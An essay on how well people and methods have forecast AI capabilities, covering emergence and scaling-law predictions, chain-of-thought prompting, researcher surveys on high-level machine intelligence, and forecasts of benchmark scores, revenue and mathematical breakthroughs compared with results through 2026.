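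In 2026 Zhao and colleagues trained between 200 and 250 small Transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the random starting values within each size. On counting and addition tasks, networks near the critical size had mostly either learned the task or failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A company normally trains its largest model only once, so luck may affect whether its progress looks sudden or steady. Results from networks this small may not apply to GPT-4, but the experiment shows how performance can really jump from one model to the next even when the odds of success change gradually.

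Berti and colleagues also report contrary evidence. An analysis by Sun and Wang of 5,755 public models on twelve benchmarks found no sharp transitions. But the models came from many developers who used different data and methods. If each family of models jumped at a different size, putting them all on one graph would blur the jumps together.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI had already used a smooth measure to predict some of GPT-4's scores. Its first step, shortly after training started, was to predict the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. It fitted a scaling law to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

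Its second prediction was for HumanEval, the programming benchmark. A single attempt at each problem gives little information about weak models, because they fail nearly every time. OpenAI instead estimated how often each model solved each problem over many attempts, then averaged the logarithms of these rates across the problems. The negative of this average fell along a power law as compute increased.

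Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, from 4 to 2.8, then 1.96 and 1.37. The typical success rate then rises from about 2% to 6%, 14% and 25%. The success rate seems to rise suddenly, although one simple formula describes the whole series.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before training finished, it predicted GPT-4's results for each group from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

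This is good evidence that developers can sometimes forecast a practical skill, but the method works only if every small model solves every problem at least once. If the small models never succeed, there is no success rate to extrapolate. OpenAI therefore could not use the method for the abilities that best fit the definition of emergence, and it reported no advance predictions for the bar exam or the other exams that made headlines.

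It also described a task on which extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. In "hindsight neglect", the model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made. For example, if a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, it was a bad bet even if he wins. Larger models had done worse on such questions than smaller ones, apparently because the outcome influenced their answers more. GPT-4 reversed the decline. Wei considered this a particularly good example of emergence and doubted that a different measure of performance would make it look predictable.

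### Abilities that nobody had asked for

Even a perfect method for extrapolating test scores would cover only the tasks people think to test, with the prompts they think to use. Some of the surprise came from abilities that existing models already had.

The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, the technique that led Minerva to write out its reasoning on MATH. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a question about how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt included an example problem about tennis balls with only its final answer. Once the example also showed the steps (two cans of three balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

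They used only eight worked examples, yet PaLM's score on GSM8K more than tripled, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

The steps seem to have helped because they put intermediate results in the text that the model continued. When the researchers had models write a row of dots instead, which also gave them more computation before answering, the scores were about the same as without any steps. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Of 50 correct answers from LaMDA, only two were reached through faulty reasoning.

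The worked examples might still have taught the model something new. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed them and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Adding the sentence raised the score of a version of InstructGPT from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of arithmetic problems, and from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four words. It did not improve answers to common-sense questions, which have fewer steps to write out.

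Kojima and colleagues also collected scores for PaLM that show how much a result can depend on the method:

| How researchers tested PaLM | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 12.5% |
| Examples with answers only | 17.9% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% |
| Examples with worked solutions | 56.9% |
| Examples with worked solutions, taking the most common of many answers | 74.4% |

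The same model could score anywhere from 12.5% to 74.4% depending on the prompt. No scaling law for loss could have predicted these differences, because the model's parameters and loss were the same each time. A forecaster in 2021 who extrapolated from scores on ordinary prompts would have missed the gains from better prompts.

The technique was hard to discover on small models because, as Wei and colleagues found, it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than if they had answered directly. This probably explains why the technique had lowered MATH scores for Hendrycks and colleagues, whose best model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Forecasters therefore had to foresee both that someone would think of the technique and that it would start to work at a model size few people could afford to test.

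Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models as recommendation systems, which websites use to suggest products or films. Larger models did this better, even though their developers had not built them for it.

### Can researchers predict abilities now?

By 2025 researchers had many more models to study, but the link between loss and test scores still looked unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a simple formula could relate score to loss for 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

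The result also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on a set of common-sense questions followed a clear trend in one study but rose and fell in another that used a different number of answer choices. The 39% figure is therefore not a general rate of predictability. It is also based on counting some S-shaped curves as irregular, although someone who knew the shape in advance might be able to predict them.

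Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because a model's answer depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but raises one wrong answer from 5% to 25%, it will now get the question wrong. A forecaster would therefore have to predict how the probability of every option changes.

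The average loss also hides differences between models. One model might have a loss of 1 on every token, while another has a loss of 0 on half of them and 2 on the rest. Both average 1, but the second would do much better on a test drawn from the half it predicts perfectly. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast a model's test scores from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier scores. After seeing the first fifth of a training run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual formula had an average error of 3.56 points, even though it was given the true later losses. But these were mostly small models whose scores did not vary much. On ten widely used benchmarks, always guessing the average score gave errors of only 2 to 9 points.

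Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, whatever their size or design. This would let a developer compare two designs by their loss alone. However, the finding can't be used to predict which abilities will appear at a loss that no model has reached yet, and it doesn't cover gains from training after pretraining.

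*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) describes a partial solution to the problem of small models that score zero. The researchers gave the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some of its words hidden. With half the words visible, models that otherwise scored almost nothing on GSM8K got more than 7% right. Scores rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model, so the researchers could fit one formula to all the results, then set the help to zero to predict how a larger model would do unaided.

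One test gave hints to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, then used their results to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times more. The hints came from a stronger model that had access to the solutions and influenced which tokens the smaller models chose. The prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while the standard method was off by 13. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

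If OpenAI had had this method in 2020, it might have been able to forecast GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic. The largest model in that test used about a third of GPT-3's training compute, so it is less clear how well the method would work for the much larger models of 2026. The method also requires a benchmark with known solutions, so someone must already have thought of the ability and written a test for it.

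## Have forecasts been more accurate since 2023?

Scaling laws can predict a score on a known benchmark, but most published forecasts since 2023 come from people using their own judgement. These forecasters have done fairly well on benchmarks with a clear recent trend. They expected AI to take much longer to produce new mathematics than it did, and they badly underestimated how much money AI companies would earn. Other forecasters have overestimated progress, especially on driverless cars and the replacement of whole professions.

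### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has helped run three very similar surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The main question in each is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents consider whether anyone could build such machines, not whether employers would use them, and they assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

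| Survey | Respondents | Year with even odds of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,714 answered this question | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although GPT-3 came out in between, and then by thirteen years in little more than a year. The 2022 respondents answered between June and August, before ChatGPT came out, and AI Impacts ran the next survey in October 2023, after GPT-4. For that survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) recruited from six conferences and journals instead of two, but they found no sign that this had much effect on the answers.

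In a separate 2019 survey, researchers also gave even odds by about 2060, but for the easier target of machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Taken literally, these answers mean researchers had moved their forecasts later, since they expected an easier goal at about the same time. However, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the 2019 team reworded many questions, which makes much of its data not directly comparable.

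### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI in two ways. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. The published date of 2047 weights both groups equally because nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts.

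A second change, asking about occupations instead of tasks, made a much larger difference. Another 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. These respondents had first considered when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have brought the obstacles to mind. They also did not receive the instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

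People with firm beliefs about the date would give similar answers to both questions, so many respondents were probably forming a rough impression on the spot. The direction of the change is more reliable than any of the dates. The date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey. For HLMI, even the wording that produced the longer wait in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with a combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

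The analysts' choices also affect the result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that they have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030, another in 2040 and a third in 2100. If analysts average the three probabilities for each year, as Grace and colleagues do, the combined chance passes 50% in 2040. If they average the dates instead, they get 2057.

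The three surveys also shared 32 questions about single tasks, such as folding laundry. Between 2022 and 2023, the even-odds date for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Comparing this with the thirteen-year change in the HLMI date is a little unfair, because researchers expected AI to manage most of the tasks within ten years, which left little room for such a large change. But the changes had a standard deviation of only two years, so none of the 32 tasks can have moved by thirteen. Researchers therefore can't have reached the new HLMI date by adding up their new estimates for these tasks. ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed their general impression of the field more than their view of any particular skill.

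### Mathematics in 2026

Some of those single-task forecasts can now be checked against results. In 2023 the researchers thought AI would take 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems worthy of today's top mathematics journals. They thought it would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2023, people had solved one of them.

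In the next survey, in December 2024, over 1,000 researchers gave a later median date for the harder goal, about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

Forecasts from 2025 were more hopeful but varied widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make new forecasts every month. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The median forecast for 2030 was about 20%.

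AI then solved two of the problems within three months. Williams (2026) gives the order of events in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a fairly famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. In October it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

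Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, the proof-checking program. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The main record of the checking is the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the next day. It describes four steps:

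1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

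In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a test of AI that would leave no room for argument. The proof came three years and eight months after the release of GPT-4.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 therefore made forecasts that were about 19 years too late for publishable theorems and 24 years too late for a Millennium problem. They may have imagined a machine working alone, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. That difference is a weak defence of the forecast about theorems, because Torres notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The cost of the work doesn't excuse the forecasts either, because Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year.

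The Clay Institute's rules may have lowered the expert panel's figure for 2030. The institute recognises a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that his forecasts depended on these rules. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so he put the chance of that at 2%. The rules can't explain the researchers' answers in 2023, which concerned only what AI could do.

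Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, about twice the panel's median. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or advertising. The estimate turned out to be only a few months early, though a rival company was the first to solve one. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

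Forecasters still underestimated progress after Navier-Stokes. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this miss alone proves little. The consistent direction of the errors is stronger evidence, because researchers, expert panels and superforecasters had all expected slower progress.

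Few people had foreseen how little work it would take to check proofs, either. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from an old rule of thumb that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form a computer can check takes forty hours. If a research paper is twenty times harder, translating OpenAI's 166 pages would have taken people 132,800 hours. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The comparison exaggerates the saving, since many computers probably worked in parallel, but the change still matters for forecasts. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof in a day, while Mayland had noted that the one Millennium problem people had solved was officially recognized seven years after publication.

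### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasts for 2025 look much better. At the start of that year the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on social media. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
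| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
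| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they show what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high, which is unusual among the forecasts in this period. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but a later correction raised that score, so the miss is now about 13 points. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some participants had not extended the benchmark's past trend, and others expected companies to hide high scores because skill at hacking might bring unwelcome attention.

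The error on revenue was larger. The starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue grew 4.8 times over the next year. By contrast, forecasters greatly overestimated how quickly Americans would become worried about technology.

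These forecasters were an unusual group. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a one-in-ten chance that it would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner, which suggests that the group wasn't accurate only because its members always predict fast progress.

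The forecasters also predicted changes in the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its models. They thought the ratings for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously would probably rise from low to medium, and both did. But they gave only a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers would rise from medium to high, and it rose. A model could reach the high rating either by inventing a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to a person with basic training. Many forecasters had argued that the first was unlikely, but they overlooked the second.

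### The expert panel in spring 2026

The expert panel has usually been more cautious. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, it forecast growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this length by timing human experts on a range of tasks. A model has an 80% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds on 80% of tasks that take an expert two hours.

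The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

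One new model can make a measure like this jump, so that rise doesn't reliably predict the rate for the rest of the year. But the panel's longer forecast does look slow. The experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, and the horizon had just doubled between two updates.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, found the same pattern elsewhere. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster than most members expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue would be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd scored his own predictions as well as everyone else's, but he included his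 worst ones, such as a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027.

He also found that some forecasts held up. Most members had expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and he reports that none had appeared. Forecasters may be better at predicting slow changes in the economy, or they may just be more inclined to predict little change.

Fast progress on benchmarks has had less effect on the panel's distant dates. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a middle date of 2050 if that happens. The definition covered only non-physical work and required AI to outperform a very good professional at no more than five times the cost. This seems an easier target than HLMI, which includes physical tasks, yet the date is three years later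 than in the 2023 survey. The groups and questions differ too much to show that experts now expect a later date, but the results suggest that experts can raise their forecasts for next year while still believing that the final steps will take decades.

### Predictions that were too optimistic

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that cars driving without human supervision provided only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024. These cars carry paying passengers, so the technology works, but it arrived years later than predicted and has spread city by city.

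The expert panel expects self-driving cars to spread quickly now. Its median forecast for 2027 is 7.3% of trips, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland predicted 2.2%, assuming the share would double every year, because he gave more weight to regulation and the time needed to build cars. He argued that AI's abilities can grow much faster than the world can put them to use.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known failed prediction about a profession. He said people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a miss. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology. Programs now help to read many kinds of scan, but radiologists also choose tests, perform procedures and discuss results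 with other doctors. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He had treated one task as a whole occupation. In the researcher surveys, forecasts for automating tasks and for automating occupations differ by 69 years.

The same site has settled five predictions and marks four of them as wrong. Those four include a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and one by Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. But the site chooses the boldest claims, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. That description fits Hassabis's prediction well but is generous to Musk's.

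### Trends and new abilities

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, shows how hard it is to tell whether a fast forecast is too fast. It described AI taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable parts of the scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July update raised this to about 75%. Revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, while scores on SWE-bench Verified and AI's contribution to research had risen more slowly.

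Then the outlook changed within weeks. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario, and called it "very unexpected". All of them now think that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. A few months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. But METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would not be surprising, so the new forecast could be another overreaction.

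Forecasters have become better at extending trends, at least over a year. In the 2021 Hypermind contest, they missed the first MATH result by almost 38 points, while the AI Digest's participants missed FrontierMath by less than one point. Some of the difference comes from the questions, since forecasters in 2025 had more past results to extend and a new record from just before they made their forecasts. Todd still made two mistakes with trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often chose a value halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although on a hard benchmark it can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

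Predicting new kinds of ability remains much harder. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd had expected a wide gap between solving them and finding an original proof. Scores rose from 40% to 94% in nine months, but he could not tell from that trend how much of the gap was left. Forecasters had the same difficulty with biological risks, because benchmarks did not show at what point a model would become useful to a beginner. In both cases, they had no past results from which to predict what a higher score would allow AI to do.
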